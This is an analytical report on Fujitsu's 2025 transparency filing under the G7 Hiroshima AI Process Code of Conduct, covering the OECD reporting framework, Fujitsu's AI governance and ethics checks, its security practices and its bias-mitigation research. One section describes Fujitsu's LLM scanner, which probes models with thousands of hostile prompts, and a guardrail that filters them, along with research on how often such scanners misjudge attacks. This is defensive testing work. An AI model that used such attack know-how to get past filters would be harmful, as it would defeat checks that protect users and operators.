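# Fujitsu's report under the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct

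## The reporting framework and Fujitsu's place in it

Fujitsu's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the Japanese technology company manages the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Fujitsu published it on 22 April 2025 as answers to a questionnaire from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. The questions follow a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, which the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, adopted in 2023. No law required Fujitsu to answer, and the OECD did not check the answers before putting them online.

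### From the Hiroshima summit to the Code of Conduct

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Japan held the rotating presidency in 2023 and hosted the leaders in Hiroshima that May, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers’ Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2023) reproduces the leaders' decision of 20 May. They told their ministers to "establish the Hiroshima AI process" and to hold discussions by the end of the year on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content on request). They suggested topics ranging from copyright to disinformation but did not yet ask for a code of conduct.

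The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is the whole initiative, and the Code of Conduct is its part for developers. In September 2023 the ministers agreed that developers urgently needed a code. On 30 October the G7 leaders welcomed the finished text in their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to commit to it. Two Japanese officials, Teramura and Iida (2025), record in *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* that in December the ministers extended a companion list of guiding principles to everyone who builds or uses AI.

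In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the governments describe their text as "voluntary guidance" and ask developers to take 11 actions:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release.
3. Report publicly what a system can do, where it falls short and what it is suitable for.
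4. Share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in security, including protection against insiders.
7. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated content, such as watermarks, where this is technically feasible.
8. Give priority to research that reduces risks to society, safety and security.
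9. Give priority to AI that helps with the world's greatest challenges, such as climate and health.
10. Help to develop international technical standards, and adopt them where appropriate.
11. Manage the quality of input data, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Some of the actions are quite detailed. Under action 1, the G7 recommends red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. It also lists dangers for developers to consider when testing, including offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But phrases such as "as appropriate" qualify much of the text and give a company wide room to decide what an action means in its own case.

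### The questionnaire

The G7 had also promised, in the Code itself, to develop proposals for monitoring tools. This task passed to Italy, which took over the presidency in 2024. After ministers adopted a declaration in Trento on 15 March, a G7 working group asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the Code. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) reports that 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft between 9 July and 6 September, including start-ups, auditing firms and global technology companies. The G7 agreed on the final questions that December, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced in *Finalization of the "Reporting Framework" for the International Code of Conduct* (2024). The OECD opened the reporting framework to submissions on 7 February 2025. It set a 15 April deadline for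 the first reports and accepted later ones as they came.

The original version has 39 questions under seven headings. In its *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the OECD marks the actions of the Code to which each heading belongs:

| Heading | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
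| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance mechanisms | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Research and investment to advance AI safety and mitigate societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

In the fifth heading, "provenance" means labels, watermarks or records that show where content came from and whether AI made it.

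The OECD specifies a yes-or-no answer for only one of the 39 questions, the one on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. The others have an open text box. One of them reads, in full, "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" Another is "How does your organization protect intellectual property, including copyright-protected content?" A company could answer either question with a paragraph of general principle or with several pages of procedures and results, and the form doesn't indicate which the OECD prefers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, notes that there is also no page limit (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

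Several questions have multiple parts. One item under the first heading covers the use of risk metrics and their caveats, outsiders' access to channels for reporting vulnerabilities, and any incentive programmes for disclosing them. The item on information security has five numbered parts, including "How often are security measures reviewed?" Each of these items has only one answer box, so a respondent can skip a part without leaving a visible blank.

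The questions are also less specific than the Code. The G7 listed weapons, hacking and self-copying models under action 1, but none of the 39 questions mentions them. The OECD instead asks how each organisation defines and classifies AI risks. A company could describe a programme that covers only fairness and data leaks and still answer every question.

### Who may report, and what the OECD checks

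The G7 wrote the Code for developers of the most advanced systems, but the OECD allowed a much wider group to report. Its definition of an advanced AI system, as Bogen and colleagues give it, covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. This includes a great deal of ordinary software. The main restriction in the OECD's original rules is that an organisation must have a base in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Fujitsu qualified because Japan is an OECD member. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea also qualified, and filled in the same form as Microsoft and OpenAI.

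Organisations that choose to take part must answer every question, attest that the information is accurate to the best of their knowledge, and report again at least every 12 months. The OECD's staff then check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that every question has an answer and that the links work. They do not "assess or verify the substance of submissions". On its public register of reports, the OECD says more broadly that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publishing them. A listing there does not endorse a company's practices or certify that the company complies with the Code.

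The OECD describes all this as monitoring the application of the Code, which overstates it. The OECD may delist an organisation that knowingly gave inaccurate information or acted out of line with its own report. But its rules provide for no routine inspection, so a customer, a journalist or a researcher would probably have to discover the problem. The 12-month rule also looks loose. The OECD listed Fujitsu's second report on 2 October 2026, more than 17 months after the first. By then, a revised version of the framework, which the OECD (2026) had launched in May, was already in use, and the first report was still on the register.

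What a reader has, then, is Fujitsu's word about Fujitsu, given with a formal assurance of good faith.

### Fujitsu and its filing

Fujitsu, founded in 1935 and based in Kawasaki, near Tokyo, is mainly an IT services company. It reports revenue of about 3.5 trillion yen for fiscal 2025 and a workforce of 99,000 in March 2026. Citing the research firm IDC, it says it is the largest provider of IT services in Japan by revenue. In the 2025 report, Fujitsu says it supplies IT systems and services mainly to companies and administrative bodies. This customer base has some bearing on how it discloses information. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first companies to report, including Fujitsu. They found that firms that sell to other businesses may have documents ready for clients but are less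 used to explaining themselves to the general public.

When the OECD (2025) announced the framework on 7 February, it named Fujitsu among 13 companies, seven of them Japanese, that had already pledged to complete the questionnaire. Twelve of the 13 had reported by 23 April, and Amazon followed at the end of October. Fujitsu also joined what Teramura and Iida describe as the Partners' Community, a voluntary group of companies and international organisations that supports governments in promoting the HAIP and encourages developers to report. Fujitsu seems to have had a smaller role in designing the questionnaire. Ema and colleagues list organisations that helped shape the framework, and the Japanese ones are NEC and NTT.

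Fujitsu's report is dated a week after the OECD's deadline, and only Rakuten's came later in that first wave. Fujitsu's report lists its reporting period as "Q2 2025". That quarter was only three weeks old at the time, so the label presumably marks when Fujitsu reported, not the period its answers cover. Bogen and colleagues count 17 pages, close to the middle of the 24 reports they studied, which run from 9 pages to Microsoft's 60. The nine Japanese reports in that set are all fairly short, at 10 to 18 pages, and Fujitsu's is among the longer ones.

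Fujitsu's report covers the company as a whole. Its answers describe group-wide rules, internal reviews, tools and research, and do not name any individual AI model, including Takane, Fujitsu's large language model for businesses. The OECD had left open whether respondents should describe a specific model or company policy, and several told Ema and colleagues that they did not know which to describe. Bogen and colleagues counted 13 company-wide reports, 10 that mixed the two approaches and one that was more model-specific.

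### Why the number of reports varies

Published accounts of the first reporting round give the number of reports as 19, 20, 24 or 25. Each figure was correct at some point in 2025, and the publication dates on the OECD's register show when.

Rakuten's report of 23 April was the nineteenth. The OECD announced the 19 reports in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, a post that its *AI Risk & Accountability* page dates to the following day. The post lists 20 names because Rakuten appears twice. The Canadian company TELUS Digital submitted the twentieth report on 28 May, so Teramura and Iida's slides of July 2025 and the OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, both give a total of 20. No more reports came until the autumn, when the Danish company Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and the Japanese company ABEJA brought the total to 24 between 15 October and 18 November. Bogen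 and colleagues examined those 24 reports. The Indian company Infosys added the twenty-fifth on 29 December.

Bogen and colleagues date the publication of the first 19 reports to the beginning of May, about a week too late. The OECD states on its page about the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* that its 2025 analysis covered 25 reports, but it covered 20. The correct total for the whole first round is 25. The analyses of 20 and 24 reports therefore cover slightly fewer than the full round, but both include Fujitsu's.

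## What Fujitsu reported about its risk checks, governance and disclosure

The OECD opens its questionnaire by asking how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". Fujitsu answers that it concentrates on ethical bias and vulnerabilities. For classification, it refers to one of its own research tools, which sorts risks by the European Union's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. It doesn't list the categories or explain what would make a risk unreasonable. Nor does it discuss the weapons, hacking and self-copying models that the G7 listed in the Code. A supplier of IT systems to companies and public bodies may well have more to fear from a biased model than from one that copies itself, but Fujitsu doesn't give this as a reason.

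Fujitsu answers "yes" to the form's one yes-or-no question, on whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. The OECD's next question covers risk metrics, reporting channels and incentives for disclosure, but Fujitsu answers only the part on channels. Its employees must report risks and incidents, and it accepts reports about product vulnerabilities from outside security researchers. Elsewhere it also lists an inquiry form for products and services, and a hotline for the media, investors and the public. It names no risk metric and no reward for people who report flaws, though it may have them. Fujitsu refers to audits that use fairness metrics on a later version of its AI governance page, which mentions changes made in March 2026.

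### Principles, committee and managers

Asked how it has built AI risk management into its governance, Fujitsu replies that it treats AI risks as important management issues and reviews its approach "as needed". The more concrete material is scattered through other answers, and begins with the Fujitsu Group AI Commitment of March 2019. This is a statement of five aims:

- to provide value to customers and society;
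- to strive for human-centred AI;
- to strive for a sustainable society;
- to respect and support people's decisions;
- to emphasise transparency and accountability.

Fujitsu (2019) calls these five points its "core principles" and promises that a committee with outside experts will examine them. The company developed them with AI4People, a European forum on the social impact of AI that Fujitsu's European laboratory had helped found.

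Hardly any AI product would clearly fail such broad aims. In fiscal 2022, Fujitsu wrote a more practical Basic Policy for AI Ethics, which sets minimum requirements for employees and allows AI only in uses that don't violate human rights. But in a white paper on its ethics work, Fujitsu (2023) says it prefers to use such texts to support decisions rather than as strongly binding rules. It fears that strict rules would force it to ban systems that offer great benefits.

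Fujitsu then set up its External Advisory Committee on AI Ethics in September 2019. The language-processing researcher Junichi Tsujii leads the six-member committee, and the others come from law, journalism, regenerative medicine, consumer affairs and ecology. It meets twice a year. Fujitsu's president and other managers attend as observers, and the board of directors receives a summary of the discussions. According to the white paper, committee members pressed Fujitsu in 2020 to specify the fields in which it would not provide AI, and in 2022 they called for a process that would require permission before a project could move on. So the committee seems to have had some influence on the rules. It does not review individual AI systems, though, and the board receives general advice from it rather than a list of difficult cases.

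Managers handle day-to-day control. Fujitsu says in the 2025 report that it has set up an AI Governance HQ. The only example it gives of the unit's work is a company-wide notice about the uses of AI that the EU's AI Act prohibits. Fujitsu doesn't say who runs the unit, who that person reports to, or how the unit relates to the AI Ethics Office it created in February 2022.

In March 2023, Fujitsu gave a better account of who can stop a project when it took questions from a study group at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). According to the minutes, METI's *第8回 AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会 議事概要* (2023), the head of AI ethics also ran the legal department at the time, and Fujitsu sometimes suspended development when it saw a possible breach of law or ethics. Services already in use were harder to interrupt, so Fujitsu would look for another way to avoid the risk, sometimes together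 with the client.

Fujitsu also says it handles AI risks as "quality issues", which puts them under the Chief Quality Officer. The company filled that post in June 2023, according to its *Sustainability Data Book 2024* (Fujitsu, 2024). The officer works through quality representatives in each business group and group company. Local staff must immediately report any serious problem in a product or service to the Risk Management and Compliance Committee at headquarters. Fujitsu's *Quality initiatives* also describes an approval step at which the company decides whether to pursue a deal.

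There is a good case for this arrangement because AI projects have to pass checks that already exist, so a new ethics office doesn't have to build its own. The weakness is that quality in IT services largely means delivering what the customer needs, and a system can do that while treating other people badly. Whether Fujitsu notices such harm depends on the ethical questions it has added to the quality process.

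### The AI Ethics Check and the AI Risk Assessment

Fujitsu has added two procedures. It uses the AI Ethics Check to decide on ethical grounds whether a piece of AI business should go ahead. In the AI Risk Assessment, it looks for quality, security and ethics risks from the early stages of a project and plans measures against them. Fujitsu says it reviews all negotiations for AI business. It doesn't set out the steps in the 2025 report, so readers have to piece them together from its other documents.

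On the governance page, Fujitsu says that specialists in technology, business development, human rights and law carry out the AI Ethics Check together, and that Fujitsu rejects any business whose risks it cannot reduce. The 2023 white paper contains a fuller description of what looks like an earlier form of the check, called AI Risk Categorization:

1. At the planning stage, the project manager, for example a salesperson or systems engineer, fills in a risk sheet.
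2. If the answers indicate low risk, the project goes ahead with a self-check sheet that covers each phase of development and operation.
3. If they indicate middle or high risk, the manager must consult an internal working group, which brings in legal, technical and sustainability staff.
4. The working group proposes ways to reduce the risks. Where serious risks remain, Fujitsu may decide that the business cannot continue and send the plan back.
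5. The people in charge repeat the self-check as the system or its use changes.

The first step is the most important because a project never reaches the specialists if its manager ticks the wrong boxes, and that manager may be the person trying to close the sale. Fujitsu defends the design by arguing that a full review of every harmless system would slow the business down.

The AI Risk Assessment probably grew out of a project that Fujitsu employee 浦下 (2023) presented at a symposium on AI quality in *安心安全なAIの提供に向けたガバナンスの取り組み*. Fujitsu's salespeople and engineers had faced more than ten guidelines totalling over a thousand pages. Specialists from across the company condensed these into about 20 items to check when negotiating a deal and about 20 more when delivering the system. A team could complete them in a day. Fujitsu made self-checks compulsory even at the lowest risk level, and staff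 completed about 200 a month, including for projects without AI. Reviewers had examined two cases rated high risk or above, and gave advice on matters such as permission to use data.

Those figures are from October 2023 and the period for the two reviews is unclear, but the figures suggest that most projects went ahead based on their own staff's assessment. Fujitsu gives no such figures in the 2025 report, so readers can't tell how many projects the company reviewed, changed or turned down.

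Asked which standards it uses, Fujitsu says its AI Risk Assessment refers to "international standards such as ISO" (the International Organization for Standardization), but it does not identify a specific one. According to the 2023 slides, Fujitsu combined its own experience with ISO/IEC 5338, a standard for the processes in an AI system's life cycle. The assessment also draws on the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which the European Commission's expert group wrote to help organisations assess their own systems. Fujitsu adds two guidelines, one on the quality of machine learning and one on its security. The quality guideline comes from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It is more than 200 pages long, and Fujitsu's specialists turned it into a spreadsheet.

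Most of Fujitsu's answers on managing risk lead back to this one assessment.

| What the OECD asked | What Fujitsu says happens in the AI Risk Assessment | What Fujitsu leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How do tests inform action on risks? | The findings go directly into a plan to reduce the risks. | An example of a finding and what it changed |
| How do you promote data quality and reduce harmful bias? | Fujitsu recommends its fairness-testing tool. | Whether a project may decline, and how Fujitsu checks data quality more generally |
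| How do you protect intellectual property, including copyrighted content? | Project members clarify rights and agree on them with the parties involved. | Whether and how it uses copyrighted works to train models |
| How do you protect privacy and prevent leaks? | Staff agree on responsibility for personal data, and analyse how attacks could expose training data. | What protection it considers sufficient |

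Fujitsu "instructs" its staff on personal data and intellectual property but only "recommends" the fairness tool. The difference may be an accident of translation. If it isn't, the tool is optional, even though it is Fujitsu's answer to bias, one of the two risks the company says it concentrates on.

### Where the checks apply

In its answer about staff training, Fujitsu says it defined the criteria for the two checks and "deployed them in Japan". Under the first heading, however, it says it is building AI risk assessments into its "global-group-wide quality assurance processes". Under the same heading, the OECD asked how the company works with stakeholders across sectors, particularly on systemic risks, and Fujitsu replied that it cooperates across its own divisions.

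The two statements can both be true if the quality process is worldwide but the AI criteria within it applied only in Japan. The earlier documents support this reading. In 2023 Fujitsu required its risk categorisation for all AI systems in the group in Japan and planned to extend it abroad, and 浦下 also listed worldwide deployment as future work. In the 2025 report, Fujitsu says it shares information from the AI Risk Assessment with its regions to help build risk management systems that suit them, which suggests that not every region already ran the same checks.

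In its Hiroshima report, Fujitsu mentions an AI ethics course for employees but gives no attendance figure. In the human rights chapter of the same data book, Fujitsu (2024) reports that 93% of all employees of its group companies in Japan took the course in fiscal 2023.

By the time of the later governance page, Fujitsu had appointed an AI Ethics Leader in each region, and each region had become responsible for its own AI Ethics Check. The safest conclusion about April 2025 is that Fujitsu had general quality rules for the whole group and AI checks in Japan. A customer outside Japan could easily have read the report and expected AI checks in their region too.

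### A hypothetical case: a hiring tool

Suppose a retailer in Osaka asks Fujitsu for a system that is trained on the retailer's past hiring decisions and ranks job applicants. Fujitsu's white paper gives biased recruitment data as an example of AI risk.

The proposal goes to the AI Ethics Check during the negotiations. A tool that helps decide who gets a job should count as more than low-risk, and the reviewers could reject it. Fujitsu's 2025 report doesn't include the criteria, so an outsider can't predict the result.

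If the deal goes ahead, the AI Risk Assessment begins. The project team agrees with the retailer on who is responsible for the applicants' personal data and who holds which rights in the system. The team also checks whether an attacker could extract applicants' records from the model. It is advised to use the fairness tool, which Fujitsu can run in an environment reserved for the retailer.

The test might show that the system ranks women below equally qualified men. Fujitsu says that such findings feed into a plan of action, but it doesn't say how large a gap would be too large, who would approve the correction, or what would happen if the retailer were content with the tool as it is.

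The retailer then puts the tool into use. When the OECD asked how companies deal with risks and misuse after deployment, Fujitsu described regular security assessments, vulnerability scans and a system for responding to incidents. A security scan would not reveal that the rankings had become less fair. Fujitsu required repeated self-checks in its 2023 white paper and promises on its later governance page to monitor fairness during operation, so the team might well catch the problem, but a reader could not know this from the 2025 report. It is also unclear whether either check would apply if the retailer were in Munich instead of Osaka.

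### Information security

Fujitsu is more specific about security than about most other subjects, and it takes the five parts of the OECD's question in order.

Fujitsu says its group-wide security standards draw on the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on the ISO/IEC 27000 series. The standards contain 165 measures, according to the 2024 data book, and Fujitsu applies them based on the importance of each information system. It classifies confidential information by importance and by who may see it, then decides on storage, access controls and encryption. Developers work on a common platform with stronger authentication and monitoring.

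Fujitsu's security teams collect information about newly discovered vulnerabilities and compare it with a database of the company's IT assets, including AI systems. If a vulnerability affects a system in the database, the team opens a ticket and tracks the repair until it is complete. *Information Security*, an older Fujitsu page linked from the 2025 report, explains that the database also covers customers' systems. Fujitsu requires a review of security measures at least once a year. In response to the question about insider threats, it reported that it also requires monitoring of privileged access and suspicious behaviour.

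These measures could apply to any IT system, but the OECD had asked for practices specific to AI, such as limiting access to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its owner's permission. Fujitsu sells its own large language model, so the question applied to it, but it never mentions weights. Its rules for confidential information may well cover them.

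Fujitsu's security answers matter because of its past incidents. In *Information security*, the current version of its security page, the company says it has had multiple serious security incidents since 2021. It admits that under its former approach, local units overlooked risks whose severity became clear only after an incident. The older version of the page ends with an apology for unauthorised access to ProjectWEB, a tool for sharing project information. Fujitsu's 2025 report does not include a history of breaches, which the OECD did not ask for.

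### What customers learn and what the public learns

On transparency, the OECD mainly asks whether an organisation publishes clear reports on the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of its advanced AI systems. It also asks how often the organisation updates these reports, how they cover new releases, and whether they include the results of safety evaluations and red-teaming.

Fujitsu says that during the contract process it clarifies a long list of matters with its customers, "according to the customer's required level". The list includes the type, size and origin of the training data, the model's accuracy and vulnerabilities, possible discrimination, the procedure for errors, and the person responsible for the system. How much Fujitsu clarifies depends on what the customer requires, and the public isn't a party to the contract. Fujitsu doesn't point to any public document of the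 kind the OECD described, or say how often it updates one.

Several other answers follow the same pattern. Fujitsu records where training data came from and who annotated it, and discloses this to customers "as needed". Asked about privacy policies for personal data, users' prompts and AI outputs, it describes its general system for protecting information and doesn't mention prompts or outputs. When the OECD asks how it shares the results of risk evaluations with governments, academia and civil society, Fujitsu cites the AI Commitment, the advisory committee, briefings for investors and the media, and its membership of industry and academic bodies. It could share results through these, but it doesn't mention sharing any. Its whole answer on communicating risk policies to users and the public is "Fujitsu discloses its initiatives on its official website."

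Disclosure by contract suits a company that sells to other companies. A bank buying a fraud detector needs details that would mean little to most readers, and some may be confidential. But contractual disclosure does little to inform the people the system is used to assess. A rejected applicant in the hiring example would learn only what the retailer chose to pass on. Fujitsu told the METI study group in 2023 that it has few direct contacts with consumers and relies on its clients to tell them about its work on AI governance.

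Fujitsu says that it shares incident information within the group, reports to government authorities "as necessary" and publishes vulnerabilities and its responses to incidents online. These arrangements cover IT systems in general. Fujitsu doesn't say whether it has had any AI incidents.

### Public benefit

Under the seventh heading, the OECD asks companies to describe, with examples, what they do to direct AI towards social and environmental benefits. Fujitsu says it works with start-ups on AI to discover drugs for hard-to-treat diseases, and plans to use forecasting and simulation to cut greenhouse gas emissions, secure food supplies and make infrastructure more resilient. For the UN Sustainable Development Goals, it cites predicting weather disasters with technology from the supercomputer Fugaku. On education, it says it shares its knowledge of AI and AI's risks with clients and the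 wider community, but it names no programme. When asked about civil society and community groups, Fujitsu says such partnerships are essential, then describes work with universities, such as courses, lectures and internships. It gives no budgets or measured results for any of this, and it introduces the examples of its own research as "based on publicly available information".

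## What the technical documents show about the tools Fujitsu names

In the 2025 report, Fujitsu relies on four of its own tools to find and reduce AI risks: the LLM Vulnerability Scanner, the LLM Guardrail, AI Ethics Risk Comprehension and AI Ethics for Fairness. It describes each in a few sentences. The only performance-related figure it gives is the 7,700 vulnerabilities it says the scanner covers. Fujitsu's papers and press releases explain in much more detail how the tools work and, in some cases, how well they perform.

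### The LLM Vulnerability Scanner and LLM Guardrail

Large language models (LLMs) learn from text to produce and analyse language. Unlike ordinary software, they sometimes reveal confidential data or produce harmful content just because a user words a request in a certain way. Fujitsu and Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel developed the scanner to find such weaknesses and the Guardrail to block attempts to exploit them.

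*Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025), an interview with four Fujitsu researchers, describes how people use the two tools. A developer selects a model from Fujitsu or another company. The scanner sends the model a large set of hostile requests, checks the replies, and shows how many attacks succeeded and how serious they were. The Guardrail can then use these findings to reject similar requests once the system is in use.

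So the Guardrail is a filter, but Fujitsu's 2025 report lists it among the tests the company runs before a system leaves development. The difference matters because a model behind a filter still has its weaknesses, and the filter helps only with the requests it recognises.

The report links to a press release of 12 December 2024 as its source for the figure of 7,700, but that release gives the number as over 3,500 (Fujitsu, 2024). The higher figure appears in Fujitsu's *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails*, an undated product page. In the July 2025 interview, a researcher mentions over 7,000 malicious prompts and 25 types of attack, and Fujitsu's *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026) gives a total of over 9,000 known vulnerabilities. The "vulnerabilities" are probably individual test prompts, in which case the 25 attack types are a better guide to the scanner's coverage.

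In the press release, the product page and the interview, Fujitsu doesn't say how many weaknesses the scanner misses or how many attacks the Guardrail stops. Its own researchers have shown why this is a serious gap. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) tested four widely used scanners from other organisations, which decide automatically whether each attack worked. The researchers labelled over a thousand replies by hand, compared their labels with the scanners' results, and found error rates of up to 37% in detecting successful attacks. A company relying on such a scanner could get a good report on a vulnerable model and release it.

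Fujitsu's scanner was not one of the four, so it may do better. Two of the paper's authors also present the scanner in the interview, so Fujitsu knows how to measure the problem and could publish the same figure for its own product.

Both tools were also new when Fujitsu filed its report. Fujitsu had planned to start field trials with the Canadian AI company Cohere in December 2024, and to offer the wider set of security tools worldwide on a trial basis from March 2025. In July 2025, one of the researchers was still expecting field trials with customers. Fujitsu doesn't say in the report how many of its projects had used the scanner, or whether any were required to use it.

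### The AI Ethics Impact Assessment

Fujitsu published a method for finding the ethical risks of an AI system in February 2022 and made it available free of charge. Fujitsu's *AI Ethics Impact Assessment* (2022), the white paper on it, starts from the observation that AI incidents tend to arise in the dealings between a system and the people around it. The analyst therefore examines those relationships one at a time. With the details from Fujitsu's *AI Ethics Impact Assessment Casebook* (2022), the procedure is as follows:

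1. Describe the system's purpose, its data, the people it affects, and whether a human makes the final decision.
2. Draw a diagram of the system's parts and the people involved, and mark each relationship between them. Fujitsu calls these relationships "interactions".
3. Look up each interaction in a table to find the ethical requirements that apply to it. Fujitsu built the table from the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and other analysts can reuse it.
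4. Imagine how the system could violate each requirement in this particular use.
5. Connect each harmful event to the factors that could cause it, and record both on the diagram.

The white paper applies this to a fictitious system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The system is trained on records of past defendants, and judges consult its scores when deciding on sentences and parole. One risk factor is that the records may be biased against dark-skinned people. In the casebook, Fujitsu adds a second factor, which is that the system uses where a defendant lives, and this can stand in for race. These factors could make the system overestimate the risk that dark-skinned defendants pose. A judge might then rely too heavily on the score, and the media might report that the system is racist. Fujitsu based the example on the controversy over a real American system, which the news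 organisation ProPublica reported on in 2016.

The method's strength is that it covers the judge as well as the model. An engineer who tested only the model's accuracy would not ask whether judges might trust the model too much.

Fujitsu (2022) tested the method on 15 of the 164 cases then in a public database of AI incidents, and says it identified every ethical issue that had occurred. The white paper describes these cases as previously unseen, which would make them a better test than the incidents used to build the method. But they were public, so the analysts probably knew how each had turned out. Fujitsu also doesn't say how many other risks the method raised, and a method that lists enough risks will nearly always include the ones that occurred.

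In the 2025 report, Fujitsu cites the white paper as an example of its published research, but does not say that its internal project review, the AI Risk Assessment, uses the white paper's method. Readers can easily confuse the review with the method because they have similar names and both draw on the work of the same EU expert group.

### AI Ethics Risk Comprehension

Fujitsu says it uses AI Ethics Risk Comprehension to identify risks throughout the life of an AI system. It announced this technology in *Promoting Trustworthy AI* (2023) and built it into a toolkit for the Impact Assessment. The technology is meant to help with the fourth step, in which the analyst has to turn a general requirement into a specific risk.

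The tool uses a database that links thousands of passages from reports of AI incidents to 150 check items. One item is whether the developers considered the "diversity and representativeness" of the people in the data. For a system that screens loan applications, the tool suggests looking at differences between men and women and at a bias towards lending to men. It then traces how the problem could pass from the developers to the model and then to the loan officer's decision.

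Fujitsu tried the tool on a job-matching website that its subsidiary Fujitsu Japan runs for Iwate Prefecture. The analysis listed 150 potentially unethical events. There are also 150 check items, so the tool may have produced one warning for each. Fujitsu concluded that all the safeguards under discussion were justified. Fujitsu doesn't say whether the analysis led to any new safeguards, or which of the 150 risks were serious.

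Fujitsu also gave the tool to its own ethical risk assessment team, cutting the time for an assessment from several days to two hours. This is good evidence that Fujitsu has used the technology internally, but weaker evidence that the technology works, because Fujitsu doesn't compare the quality of the faster and slower assessments. The time saved may still matter a great deal in a company that reviews every AI deal, since staff are more likely to do a two-hour assessment properly than one that takes days.

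### AI Ethics for Fairness

The best-documented technology in the report is AI Ethics for Fairness, a tool for finding and reducing bias. Fujitsu offers it through Kozuchi, a platform it launched in April 2023 for customers to try out its AI technologies. According to *Fujitsu AI Ethics for Fairness*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the user starts with a dataset and chooses the outcome to predict and the attributes to protect, such as gender. The software checks the data for bias. The user then trains a model, applies a correction and compares the versions for accuracy and fairness.

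In introductory slides on the tool, Fujitsu (2023) explains disparate impact, a common measure of fairness that divides a minority group's acceptance rate by the majority's. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is generally evidence of an adverse effect on the minority.

The measure can miss serious discrimination. *One-vs.-One Mitigation of Intersectional Bias*, by the Fujitsu researchers Kobayashi and Nakao (2020), shows this with an invented set of loan applications. The numbers of people below fit the percentages in that example.

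| Group | Applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Non-white men | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| White women | 15 | 13 | 86.7% |
| White men | 30 | 24 | 80% |

The lender accepts 6 of the 9 non-white applicants (66.7%) and 37 of the 45 white applicants (82.2%). The ratio for race is 66.7 / 82.2 = 0.81, which passes. The lender accepts 72.2% of women and 83.3% of men, so the ratio for gender is 0.87, which also passes. Yet it rejects every non-white woman. Researchers call this intersectional bias because it appears only when two attributes are considered together.

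Kobayashi and Nakao's remedy is to compare the subgroups in pairs. Four subgroups form six pairs, and each applicant belongs to a subgroup that appears in three of them. An existing method for correcting bias gives a verdict on the applicant in each of the three comparisons, along with a probability of acceptance. The researchers combine these into a score:

*T* = *wV* + (1 − *w*)*R*

Here *V* is the share of favourable verdicts, *R* is the average probability, and *w* is a weight, equal to 3/4 when there are four subgroups. An applicant with two favourable verdicts out of three and an average probability of 0.6 scores 0.75 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65. The method then sets a separate pass mark for each subgroup to maximize accuracy while keeping unfairness below a limit the user sets.

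They tested this on two well-known datasets, one of 45,222 people from the US census and one of 6,167 criminal defendants. One of their measures of unfairness was the largest gap between any subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall rate. On the census data, an uncorrected model had a gap of 0.28, and their method reduced this to 0.04 when combined with one of the existing corrections. When they used a different measure, based on error rates, unfairness on the census data fell from 0.19 to 0.03, but accuracy also fell, from about 0.82 to 0.74. On the defendants' data, their method was not significantly less accurate than the existing methods.

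On the tool's web page, Fujitsu advertises its "unique intersectional bias mitigation technology" but doesn't identify the method. It may well be Kobayashi and Nakao's, but their results may not apply to the product. The slides also describe a trial with real data from an Italian bank. The tool showed that foreign women passed the bank's screening far less often than women overall or foreigners overall. Fujitsu says it made the model much fairer without reducing accuracy, but gives no figures.

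Separate pass marks also mean that two applicants with the same score can get different answers because of their race or gender. Whether a lender or employer may legally do this depends on the country. Fujitsu warns in the slides that the tool may not accurately capture real social discrimination and that users must check the results themselves.

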